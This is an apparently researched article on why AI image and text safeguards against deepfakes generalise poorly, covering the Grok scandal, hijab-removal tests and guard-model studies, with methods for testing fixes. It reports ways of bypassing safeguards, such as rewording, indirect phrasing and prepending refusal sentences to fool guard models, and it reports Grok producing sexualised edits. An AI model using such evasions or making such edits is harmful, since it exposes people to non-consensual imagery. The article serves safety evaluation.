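The Canadian commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded in June that X and xAI had built layered safeguards but had not demonstrated that they worked. He reported that X had removed 126 posts flagged by Canadian users, but that xAI, when asked for similar figures for its own app and website, said it had no reliable way to produce them. That may explain why the companies couldn't show that the safeguards worked. According to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, he recommended suspending the image generator until the companies could show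 that their safeguards would prevent sexualised deepfakes. xAI refused, and his office can't force it to comply, but the company agreed to send quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence of how well the safeguards work.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had let users make sexualised images of people without their consent, according to Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) summarises the same allegation. Both headlines suggest that the dispute is partly about whether the gaps were mistakes. This matters for testing whether a fix generalises, because if a company deliberately leaves its own website out of a fix, a better filter on X will not close the gap on that website.

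### Hijabs, turbans and a nun's habit

The January scandal also included edits other than bikini images. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, had posted a photograph of herself on X in a fur coat and hijab. According to the lawsuit she filed in November 2026, users replied by asking Grok for explicit versions, and Grok posted them. The lawsuit says some showed her in lingerie, one removed her hijab and the rest of her outfit, and others had insults written on her forehead. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) notes that she has not yet proved these claims in court.

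She also alleges that when she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. If that is true, it is about the narrowest fix in any of these cases.

The rule X announced two weeks later was about revealing clothing, so it did not clearly apply to a picture of a woman in a long-sleeved dress with her hair uncovered. In a policy brief that same month, AI Forensics gave the removal of a Muslim woman's hijab as an example of harm that definitions based on sexually explicit content miss.

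The Guardian's hijab test that autumn was more a test of whether safeguards against undressing also prevent a related harm than a retest of one company's patch. The safeguards in ChatGPT and Grok did not prevent it, and Gemini refused at first but complied when the request was reworded.

*ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit. Gemini did the same, although it refused the first request about the turban. The gap therefore does not seem to be specific to Muslim women. The systems treated religious dress as ordinary clothing, harmless to change as long as no nudity resulted.

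Claude replied that it would not remove a real woman's hijab even if it could edit images. Since it can't, that reply shouldn't count as a pass.

Grok called the hijab edit a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". It refused to remove the dress but offered to replace it with underwear or "a partial reveal". Nine months earlier, X had announced that the Grok account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. The woman in the Guardian's picture did not exist, so the offer did not break X's promise, but it suggests that Grok's safeguards covered little beyond full nudity.

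ChatGPT's behaviour also seemed inconsistent with its January response to Reuters, which objected to editing people without consent, "especially in a way that alters their clothing or appearance". Removing a hijab does both. The simplest explanation is that Reuters stated in its prompts that the subjects hadn't consented and the Guardian didn't, though OpenAI had also released new image models in between. When the Guardian pressed ChatGPT, it acknowledged that uncovering a woman's hair could violate her privacy or religious practice. This shows that the model can state the principle once somebody raises it, but not that the image safeguards apply it.

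The evidence is thinner than the headlines suggested. The Guardian's test produced a handful of outcomes and no refusal rates. bdnews24.com's *AI disrobing hijabs* (2026) describes the two chatbots as "allowing or eventually allowing" the edit, so at least one may not have complied at once. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) stresses that the portraits were AI-generated and that the chatbots might treat a photograph of a real woman differently. That is possible, but it's hard to see how they would distinguish the two. Gemini's first refusal cited the consent of real people, so it evidently treated the invented woman as real or didn't check whether she was. If Al-Khatahtbeh proves her allegations, they would show that Grok made the same edit to a real woman.

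OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic declined to comment to the Guardian. No company appears to have announced a fix, so there is nothing to retest yet. There is already evidence of harm, however. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, analysed 1,326 posts of AI-generated anti-Muslim imagery from India and found that sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions. Eviane Leidig, its research director, told the Guardian that de-veiling may not clearly break platforms' rules "but it's still harmful".

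### Fixes that held

Some fixes still worked when they were tested again, and one also protected people whose cases had not prompted it. ElevenLabs created its list of blocked voices in response to a robocall that faked Joe Biden's voice. In CCDH's May 2024 test, the list also protected Kamala Harris, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer. This was a modest success, given the list's other gaps.

Midjourney blocked plain requests in August 2024, and the Grok account refused most plain requests for bikinis in January 2026. Testers got past both restrictions with small changes. They reworded their requests to Midjourney, and with X they asked for a different garment or used a different Grok product. A company that tested its fix only by repeating the request that caused the scandal would have missed these failures.

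The Reuters comparison is also encouraging. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama had not been at the centre of the January scandal, yet they refused the requests that Grok accepted, for people they had no reason to recognise. Gemini was less consistent in WIRED's June test, where the picture it did make showed a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Her fame did not prevent this. The scene was demeaning, but the request may have got through because it did not plainly ask for anyone to be undressed.

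## Why does a fix for known cases miss similar ones?

Some gaps in a fix come from decisions about scope, as when X left Grok's own website out of its ban on revealing edits. Others have a technical cause. A company often can't state a rule against a harm precisely enough for software to apply it, so it collects examples and trains a filter or guard model on them. The examples nearly always fit more than one rule, and the software may apply a different rule from the one the company intended.

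### Two rules that agree on every example

Suppose an image company gets complaints about fakes of a fictional Senator Hale. It trains a filter on three prompts that it wants to block and three that it wants to allow. Two different rules would get all six right:

| Prompt | Right decision | Rule A: block the name "Hale" | Rule B: block compromising scenes of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: Senator Hale taking a bribe | block | block | block |
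| Training: Senator Hale in handcuffs | block | block | block |
| Training: Senator Hale drunk at a bar | block | block | block |
| Training: a lighthouse at dawn | allow | allow | allow |
| Training: two dogs playing chess | allow | allow | allow |
| Training: a crowded street market | allow | allow | allow |
| New: Mayor Ruiz taking a bribe | block | **allow** | block |
| New: Senator Hale opening a library | allow | **block** | allow |

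Nothing in the training prompts favours Rule B. On the new prompts, Rule A allows the fake of the mayor and blocks a harmless picture of the senator, so one wrong rule causes both a miss and an over-refusal.

Adding the two new prompts to the training set would rule out Rule A, but the filter might still not learn Rule B. It could instead learn to block the words "bribe", "handcuffs" and "drunk", which would get all eight prompts right but miss a fake of Mayor Ruiz kissing a stranger.

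*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests why training tends to settle on the simpler rule. It separates the content that makes a prompt harmful from surface features that only tend to accompany harm in the training data, such as the word "exploit". A model learns from its errors, and a single word is easier to learn than the meaning of a sentence. Once the model can get the right answer from the word alone, it makes few errors from which to learn the meaning. The paper presents this as an intuition and does not prove that training always works this way.

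*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that some defences for AI agents had come to depend on surface features such as trigger words. These defences missed 73 to 86 percent of attacks that avoided those features, and blocked 25 to 71 percent of harmless content.

A guard model can learn the wrong rule from a dataset without anyone noticing. WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for guard models, contains 21,286 chatbot answers to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". Each label is sensible, since a refusal is usually harmless. But a guard model trained on them could learn that any answer worded like a refusal is safe.

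Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested this on WildGuard, a guard model trained on that dataset. WildGuard caught 67 percent of the harmful answers in their test. They then added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of each answer without changing the rest. WildGuard switched its verdict to "unharmful" on 38 percent of all the harmful answers, more than half of those it had caught. Three control sentences, including one that named the capital of France, together changed its verdict on fewer than 1 percent.

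Another dataset, GR-Train, does contain some refusals labelled harmful, but only 114 out of 19,750. The two guards trained on it still changed their verdicts on 16 and 22 percent of harmful answers when Feng and colleagues tried three versions of the refusal sentence. Two guards trained on a dataset with a wider variety of safe answers changed their verdicts on only 5 or 6 percent, not much more than with the control sentences. These guards differ in other ways too, so the data may not fully explain the gap.

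### How a similarity filter works

Some filters compare each new prompt with stored examples, much as a face matcher compares faces. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, describe the usual design:

1. The company stores a set of forbidden prompts, $\mathcal{P}$.
2. A text encoder turns each of them into an embedding, a list of numbers. Prompts with similar meanings should get similar lists.
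3. When a user enters a prompt $p$, the encoder turns it into an embedding $f(p)$ as well.
4. The filter measures the similarity $S$ between $f(p)$ and each stored embedding, and blocks the prompt if any of the results is above a threshold $\tau$.

$$\text{block } p \quad \text{if} \quad S\big(f(p), f(p^*)\big) > \tau \quad \text{for at least one } p^* \in \mathcal{P}$$

(The paper prints the inequality the other way, but its text describes the rule given here.) $S$ is usually cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they have little in common.

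The company has to choose the threshold. Suppose it has stored only "Senator Hale in handcuffs", and the encoder gives four new prompts the following similarities, which are invented:

| New prompt | Right decision | Similarity | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Hale under arrest | block | 0.93 | block | block | block |
| Senator Hale opening a library | allow | 0.84 | allow | **block** | **block** |
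| Mayor Ruiz in handcuffs | block | 0.76 | **allow** | **allow** | block |
| A lighthouse at dawn | allow | 0.12 | allow | allow | allow |

At a threshold of 0.9, the filter misses the harmful prompt about the mayor. At 0.7 it catches that prompt but also refuses the harmless one about the senator, and at 0.8 it makes both mistakes. No threshold gets all four prompts right, because the stored prompt is closer to the harmless prompt about the same person than to the harmful prompt about someone else. A real encoder might rank them differently, but a name makes up a large part of such a short prompt. The company could also store "Mayor Ruiz in handcuffs", but then it would be building a list of names by adding one after each complaint.

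Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this trade-off on real prompts. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and used a language model to write a blunt, a direct and an indirect version of each, all asking for the same thing. One of the safeguards tested, Latent Guard, is closely related to the similarity filter. It checks whether a prompt is more like the average of 100 harmful prompts or the average of 100 harmless ones.

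Karne focused mainly on requests that the protected chatbot would answer, since those are the ones a filter needs to stop. At a threshold that blocked 1 percent of ordinary chat prompts, Latent Guard missed 76 percent of the indirect requests that the chatbot answered. A threshold that blocked 10 percent of ordinary prompts would still have missed about half. Going from 1 to 10 percent would block another 90,000 harmless requests a day on a service that receives a million of them.

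Zhang and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by comparing a prompt with groups of both harmful and harmless examples. Their system then blurs the offending part of the picture instead of refusing. It removed 96.7 to 99.7 percent of the exposed body parts that a nudity detector found, compared with 71 to 75 percent for a standard filter on finished images. They did not test it on pictures of real people.

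### Guard models on familiar and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Developers may have trained their guard models on the public prompts or similar ones, so the new prompts are a better test of how a model handles unfamiliar cases. The table shows the percentage of public and new prompts that each model judged correctly, for the nine models whose results Young reports separately for the two sets.

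| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop (points) | Drop on harmful prompts only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
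| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

The last column, a rough calculation from Young's published totals, matters because the public set includes 500 harmless conversations, while all but ten of the new prompts are harmful. A guard that allows nearly everything will score well on the public set and badly on the new one, even if it handles new prompts no differently from familiar ones. The different mix of prompts explains the whole drop for the larger Llama Guard, which caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. But it doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, the best performer on public prompts, which still loses more than 50 points.

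The new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote many of them to sound like ordinary business or research questions. In one published example, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to a database. A guard model could reasonably let that through.

Karne's experiment avoids this problem because every request appears in all three wordings. With each guard set to block 1 percent of ordinary prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 percent of the blunt versions but only 15 percent of the indirect ones. Qwen3Guard's rate fell from 99 to 40 percent and WildGuard's from 99 to 54. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks requests against a written policy, had the smallest drop, from 76 to 59.

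Indirect requests can still draw harmful answers, so their milder wording doesn't by itself justify a guard treating them more leniently. Karne examined 344 requests that the chatbot refused when they were blunt but answered when they were softened. Two automated graders agreed that the chatbot had given at least one harmful answer to 86 percent of them.

In another test, Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activity differed between blunt and indirect wordings, then added that difference to the activity while the model read indirect requests. The share of requests it flagged rose from 26 to 100 percent, even though their wording stayed the same. A random change of the same size had no effect. This guard therefore seems to treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm, although the experiment tested only one guard and one way of changing its activity.

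The chatbot had the same weakness. It answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. This shared weakness limits what a company can gain from several layers of safeguards. When Karne combined all seven monitors and held the total rate of false alarms at 1 percent, they let through 184 of the 344 requests, more than the 153 that the best single monitor let through.

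Safeguards also work less well for kinds of harm that are rare in the training data, which is closer to the problem of minor officials. After standard training, the three chat models in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave harmful answers to 16.5 percent of test prompts about common types of harm and 29.7 percent of those about rare types, each of which made up less than 5 percent of the training data. Training in stages cut the rates to 4.4 and 7.5 percent, but the rate for rare types was still about 1.7 times as high.

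Commercial models can be just as uneven. According to *aiXamine* (2026), Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of one safety test and below 70 in three others, and its successor closed only part of the gap. *aiXamine* calls this "behavioral overfitting", meaning that training makes a model refuse more often in the situations it targets but not in others.

If the same holds for people, real complaints would give a guard many training examples about presidents and pop stars and hardly any about county clerks. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

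### How far a fix built from a few examples reaches

After a scandal, a company may have only a handful of examples to work from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection so few examples can provide. They took six known techniques for getting round a chatbot's safeguards and gave each of five defences as few as one successful example per technique. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful topics, to give the defences more to learn from.

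The best defence retrained a guard model on the imitations. Given one example of each technique, it cut the success rate of further attempts by 99.6 percent, and that of attempts using unseen, altered versions of the techniques by 93.6 percent. Of every 1,000 attempts that would have worked before the fix, about 4 still worked if they used the original technique and about 64 if they used an altered one.

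The type of defence mattered a lot. One of the five defences searched prompts for text patterns, much as a name list searches for names. It did very well against the original techniques but lost much more of its effect against the altered ones. The imitations also helped the retrained guard. An average of 12 percent of attempts got past it without them, compared with 1.3 percent when it had the full set.

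Peng and colleagues describe the altered versions as "out-of-distribution", but each was a variation on a technique the defence had already been exposed to. They did not hold back a whole technique to test the defence on, so the 93.6 percent applies only to close relatives of the known cases. If a fake of one senator prompted a fix, a reworded request about the same senator would clearly be a close relative, but it is less clear whether the same request about an unknown mayor would be.

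*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the idea in a guard model that keeps updating as new attacks appear. The paper starts from another measurement of the gap, in which Llama Guard blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but far fewer when the same prompts took forms its training hadn't covered.

### Removing a person from an image model

A company can also go beyond filtering and alter the image model itself. Concept erasure changes a model so that it can no longer produce a chosen person, object or style. Many existing methods retrain the link between words and pictures so that a celebrity's name produces something else, such as a picture of a different person.

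In *VisualErase*, Xiang and colleagues tried to remove both the face and its link to the name from the model. They retrained it on 50 pairs of pictures to turn each picture of Taylor Swift into a copy with an invented woman in her place.

Image models of this type learn by removing noise. In ordinary training, a program mixes random noise into a picture, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can subtract it and recover the picture. Xiang and colleagues changed the correct answer. If $z_t$ is the noisy picture of Swift, $z_{\text{ref}}$ is the copy with the invented woman, and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the proportions of picture and noise in the mixture, the model has to predict

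$$\epsilon_{\text{redir}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

Subtracting this "noise" from the noisy picture of Swift leaves a picture of the invented woman. The model is trained both with the original prompt and without a prompt, so the change doesn't depend on anyone typing Swift's name.

The results show how much an erasure tied to words can leave behind. They give the percentage of images in which GIPHY's celebrity detector named Swift as its top match:

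| Test | Original model | ESD, an earlier method | STEREO, a more robust method | *VisualErase* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts for Swift | 100 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Most successful of six indirect routes through text | 100 | 98 | 0 | 8 |
| A route that uses no text | 100 | 96 | 94 | 6 |

A company that tested ESD only with ordinary prompts would think it had removed Swift from most pictures, although she was still almost fully recoverable. STEREO passed every text-based test, but the model could still draw her. *VisualErase* attributes the 8 percent to the false matches mentioned earlier, but Xiang and colleagues don't explain the 6 percent that way.

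Erasing one person is meant to leave the model's pictures of everyone else unchanged, so it doesn't protect them. During training, *VisualErase* penalizes changes to how the model draws other things. If erasing Swift also removed other singers, researchers would count that as damage. The study checked for damage on a general set of everyday scenes and found that picture quality barely changed, but it did not report whether other celebrities still looked like themselves.

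Han and Li (2026) did run that check in *ForceForget*, although they erased nudity, artistic styles and objects, not people. After removing nudity, they asked the model for 2,750 pictures of 110 celebrities, and the celebrity detector recognised the right person in 90.7 percent. Models treated with two rival methods, MACE and Co-Erasing, failed to produce the celebrities' likenesses. Removing one thing can therefore make a model worse at drawing people who have nothing to do with it.

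One test suggests that an erasure designed for text prompts may also give little protection against uploaded pictures, although the test involved nudity and not identity. When Han and Li gave the altered models a nude picture to start from, the five earlier methods they compared removed less than 30 percent of the nudity, while *ForceForget* removed 96.4 percent.

Neither study can measure how well erasure protects unknown people. Both score their pictures of people with the GIPHY detector, which recognizes only celebrities. As in OpenAI's test of DALL·E 3, a perfect likeness of a county clerk would therefore count as a success. The original model probably can't draw the clerk from her name anyway, so there would be little to erase. *VisualErase* also used the detector to find Swift's face in the training pictures, so applying the method to a clerk would require another way to find her face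 and several dozen photographs of her.

### Training that does carry over

Safeguards don't have to learn the wrong rule. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on others that it had not seen. What it learned depended mainly on which wordings appeared among the harmful examples and which among the harmless ones:

| Training examples | Unseen indirect requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts blocked |
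|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, plus ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, plus ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, each in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% |

In the third version, almost all the indirect examples were harmful, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. Adding harmless prompts with the same range of wordings removed most of that over-refusal. The guard's average detection rate on 24 other test sets also rose from 44 to 55 percent. In the invented example, the equivalent would be to train on harmful and harmless pictures of the senator, the mayor and many other people, so that no name is always paired with the same answer.

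More training data can also make a guard worse. In another version, Karne started from the requests in their original wording and added 1,350 harmless prompts that sounded suspicious, a common remedy for over-refusal. The guard then caught only 4 percent of the unseen indirect requests. The added prompts were mostly indirect and all labeled "safe", so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Even the best-balanced training made the guard block more harmless questions that contained an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The share blocked rose from 0.4 percent to 9 percent.

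Training a model to detect one kind of harm can help it detect another. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then had them judge whether an AI agent had done something dangerous. The models improved 75 percent as much as they would have if trained on the second task itself.

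The researchers gave their models a written question for each task, which makes this the closest of these experiments to training on stated rules. But the models did not always answer the question they were given. A model trained to spot only cyberattacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation too. When the researchers showed it similar conversations and asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes for the harmful ones. It had evidently learned a rule from the examples and applied it regardless of the instructions. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems. A company that gives a guard model a written policy covering everyone therefore still needs to check that the model applies it.

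*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small guard model that recognised most kinds of unsafe prompt even when its developers had left those topics out of its training. The one notable exception was copyright, where its accuracy fell to 62.2 percent. Safeguards for people's likenesses may have a similar weakness, because the harm in a fake often depends on who is in it and whether they agreed, just as whether a picture breaks copyright depends on who owns the original and what they have allowed.

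## How can a tester find out whether a fix covers the whole category?

An outsider can't see which rule a safeguard has learned, but can test for it by sending requests that the likely rules would treat differently. In the invented example of Senator Hale, the request to depict Mayor Ruiz taking a bribe was such a test, because only a filter that had learned more than Hale's name would block it.

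If the company behind the filter announces that it has fixed the problem, a tester who repeats the request that caused the scandal will learn only whether the problem is fixed for Hale.

### The same request about different people

The tester should put people of very different prominence into the same scene: Hale, other senators, mayors, county clerks and people who hold no office. Official lists of election winners are a better source of names than a language model, which can list only people it has learned about.

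The famous and obscure people in a test should be as alike as possible apart from their fame. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked an OpenAI image model to make faces look like members of various groups. The model refused more often when the request used the word "gay" than when it used "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black and White ones. If the famous and obscure people also differ in ethnicity, for example, the tester could mistake an effect of ethnicity for an effect of fame.

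Outside experts who tested an early OpenAI model saw something like a prominence effect with organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it might not refuse when the user gave a lesser-known name or a symbol.

### Cases the fix was not built on

A held-out case is one that the company did not use in making the fix. People are only one thing to hold out:

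| What changes | Case that prompted the fix | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Senator Hale | other senators, Mayor Ruiz, a county clerk |
| Wording | "taking a bribe" | "pocketing an envelope of cash from a builder" |
| Act | taking a bribe | drunk at a bar, kissing a stranger |
| Language | English | Spanish, Vietnamese |
| Product | the chatbot | the phone app, the developer API |
| Input | a typed name | an uploaded photograph |

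It helps to change one of these at a time. If a request in Spanish about the mayor gets through, the tester can't tell whether the change of person or the change of language was responsible. A few combinations are still worth trying at the end, since real users will try them.

Somebody who didn't work on the fix should write the held-out wordings, because developers can't test for an expression they don't know. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained image models to refuse requests for pictures of feet. The models refused most prompts containing the word "feet" and no prompts for safe subjects. But when a prompt used "secondary balance units", a rare expression for feet, only one of the models ever refused.

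A held-out case also stops being useful once the company trains on it, which may happen if the tester sends the company a list of requests that got through. A careful tester therefore keeps some cases in reserve.

### Harmless requests

Each harmful request needs a matching harmless request about the same person, such as one about Senator Hale opening a library. Otherwise a safeguard that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

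Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, built such pairs by turning about 1,800 harmless prompts into harmful ones. They tried them on DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API and through a ChatGPT-based website. One category covered sensitive information about individuals, and its harmless prompts included a request to picture James Bond's driving record:

| Route to DALL·E 3 | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Difference (points) |
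|---|---|---|---|
| API | 55.0% | 7.5% | 47.5 |
| Website | 93.0% | 88.0% | 5.0 |

The website refused almost everything in this category, whether harmful or harmless, so a tester who sent only the harmful prompts would have judged it far safer. For illegal activities, it refused more of the harmless prompts (74 percent) than of the harmful ones (67 percent). The website figures come from 100 prompts of each kind. The table also shows why testing one product reveals little about another, even when both run the same model.

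Some generators often return no image. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2 percent of requests, including one for a bartender who had just taken an order. The rate for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 was 0.3 percent. So if Nano Banana 2 returned no image for a fifth of requests for fakes of a county clerk, that wouldn't be evidence that it protects clerks.

For tools that edit uploaded pictures, a tester should also try a harmless instruction on a compromising photograph and a harmful instruction on an ordinary one. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested editing tools with different combinations of picture and instruction. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT editor blocked 87.1 and 81.6 percent of edits with a harmful purpose, and 14.0 and 11.5 percent of harmless edits to safe pictures. But when the picture itself contained violence or hate and the instruction was neutral,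 such as "improve the image quality", they blocked only 24.2 and 22.4 percent, so they were evidently reacting mainly to the words.

### Three outcomes

A system may refuse a request (counting filter blocks as refusals here), produce a picture without a recognisable likeness, or produce one with a recognisable likeness. Hoag and colleagues scored their generators by these three outcomes and calculated every rate as a share of all prompts, so the three shares add up to 100 percent.

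Testers can easily misread a picture without a likeness. Suppose a tester asks for 100 fakes of a county clerk by name, then 100 more using an uploaded photograph, and gets these invented results:

| Request | Refused | Picture, no likeness | Picture with likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed name | 5 | 94 | 1 |
| Uploaded photograph | 5 | 10 | 85 |

The safeguard did almost nothing in either row. The clerk was safe in the first row only because the model didn't know the clerk's face. Meta AI's failed picture of Zohran Mamdani was a real case of this kind. Two testers could both misjudge the safeguard from the first row, one by counting likenesses and reporting that the clerk is 99 percent safe, the other by counting refusals and reporting that the safeguard fails 95 percent of the time.

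Harmless requests can also help a tester tell a safeguard from a model's inability to draw someone. If the model can't draw the clerk opening a library, that inability probably also explains its failure to draw the clerk taking a bribe. If it draws a good likeness in the library scene but a stranger in the bribery scene, a safeguard is probably the cause. This check fails for a system like DALL·E 3, which was meant to keep public figures' likenesses out of harmless pictures as well.

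Scoring the pictures is hard. Hoag and colleagues chose the best of fourteen vision models as their detector, and it was correct on 67.7 percent of the images in a trial set. It also had to recognise each subject unaided, so it cannot score pictures of obscure people such as county clerks. The celebrity-recognition programs used in other studies have the same limitation. For obscure people, the tester needs reference photographs and human raters who compare them with the output without knowing which group each subject belongs to.

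Refusals can also be ambiguous. Nano Banana's API had no error code for blocked content, so Hoag and colleagues had to treat the code "unknown" as a refusal. Resending such a request later helps a tester tell a block from a technical fault.

### The coverage gap and the transfer ratio

Two calculations summarise the results. The coverage gap, the refusal rate for prominent people minus the rate for less prominent ones, compares groups at one moment. The transfer ratio compares the effects of a fix:

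$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}$$

$P$ is the refusal rate on the cases that prompted the fix, and $H$ is the refusal rate on held-out cases. A transfer ratio of 1 means that the fix raised both rates by the same amount, and 0 means that it didn't raise $H$.

Suppose the tester measured refusals before and after the fix for Hale. All the numbers are invented:

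| People in the request | Refused before | Refused after | Gain (points) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Hale, the named case | 10% | 98% | 88 | |
| Other senators, equally famous | 10% | 60% | 50 | 50 ÷ 88 ≈ 0.57 |
| Local officials | 10% | 15% | 5 | 5 ÷ 88 ≈ 0.06 |

The other senators got more than half the benefit that Hale did, and local officials got almost none. The coverage gap between those senators and local officials was zero before the fix and 45 points after it, but the fix made nobody less safe. Withdrawing it would close the gap but leave everyone exposed, so a tester should always report each group's coverage rate along with the gap.

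The transfer ratio can also mislead in other ways. If the system already refused 95 percent of requests about local officials and now refuses 97 percent, the ratio is only 0.02, even though local officials were already well protected. A fix that makes the system refuse every request gets a high ratio, and the tester can see the problem only in the results for the harmless requests. The tester should also calculate separate ratios for people, wordings, acts, languages and products, because an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

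### A real fix, measured in this way

Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, published enough detail to work out a transfer ratio, though not for an image generator. They studied a vision model that highlights the part of a picture matching a phrase. It had no way to refuse, so when somebody typed "the criminal" it had to pick out a person. The researchers trained it to refuse phrases that describe something nobody can see in a photograph, such as a person's religion, then tried it on 4,317 real photographs:

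| Phrases | Refused | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Identity phrases used in the training | 99.7% | |
| Identity phrases held out from the training | 62.0% | 0.62 |
| Identity phrases from outside the researchers' benchmark | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| Phrases the model should answer, such as "the child" | 1.2% | |

I calculated the ratios using a starting refusal rate of zero, because the original model couldn't refuse. The fix carried over fairly well to phrases from the same benchmark but poorly to the rest, and it caused very little over-refusal.

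Even the 12.5 percent overstates the fix's reach. Of the eight identity phrases in the last group, the model refused only "the disabled person" and none of the seven about nationality and migration, such as "the immigrant". An average over local officials could similarly hide that one mayor is well protected and seven are not, so testers should check the results for each person.

The paper's headline measure is more favorable. It is the probability that the model gives a higher refusal score to a phrase it should refuse than to one it should answer. For the eight unfamiliar phrases this was 0.873, where chance would be 0.5. The model usually ranked these phrases correctly, but most of their scores were still too low to trigger a refusal. A tester should count refusals, because those are what users experience.

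### How many people, and how many attempts?

A tester learns much less from ten requests about the same mayor than from one request about each of ten mayors, because a system that recognises the one mayor's name may refuse every request about him or her. Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for clusters. The standard error measures how far a result is likely to be from the true value by chance. Score each refusal as 1 and every other outcome as 0, and let $d_{k,a}$ be the score of request $a$ about person $k$ minus the overall refusal rate. With $n$ requests in total, the corrected standard error is

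$$SE_{\text{corrected}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{a<b} d_{k,a}\,d_{k,b}}$$

where $SE$ is the ordinary standard error for $n$ independent requests. The added term compares each pair of results for the same person. It is large when a person's results tend to fall on the same side of the average.

Suppose a tester sends ten requests about each of 20 officials, and the system refuses half of the 200. If the results are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. But if the system treats each official the same way every time, the test has only 20 independent results, and the margin is about 22 points. Miller found similar differences in real tests. Correcting for related questions almost doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that asked each question in several languages, and tripled it on a reading test.

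Repeating an identical request is still useful, because systems don't always give the same answer. Datta and colleagues sent each request five times and found that the OpenAI model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. But each extra repeat helps less. In Miller's example, asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few attempts per person, the tester should add more people.

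The number of people needed depends on the size of the gap. If each person counts as a single result, 20 people per group would be enough to detect the invented gap between 60 and 15 percent, but a gap between 98 and 93 percent would be hard to distinguish from chance even with 100 per group.

#### Zero failures

A test with no failures doesn't prove that a safeguard never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

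$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

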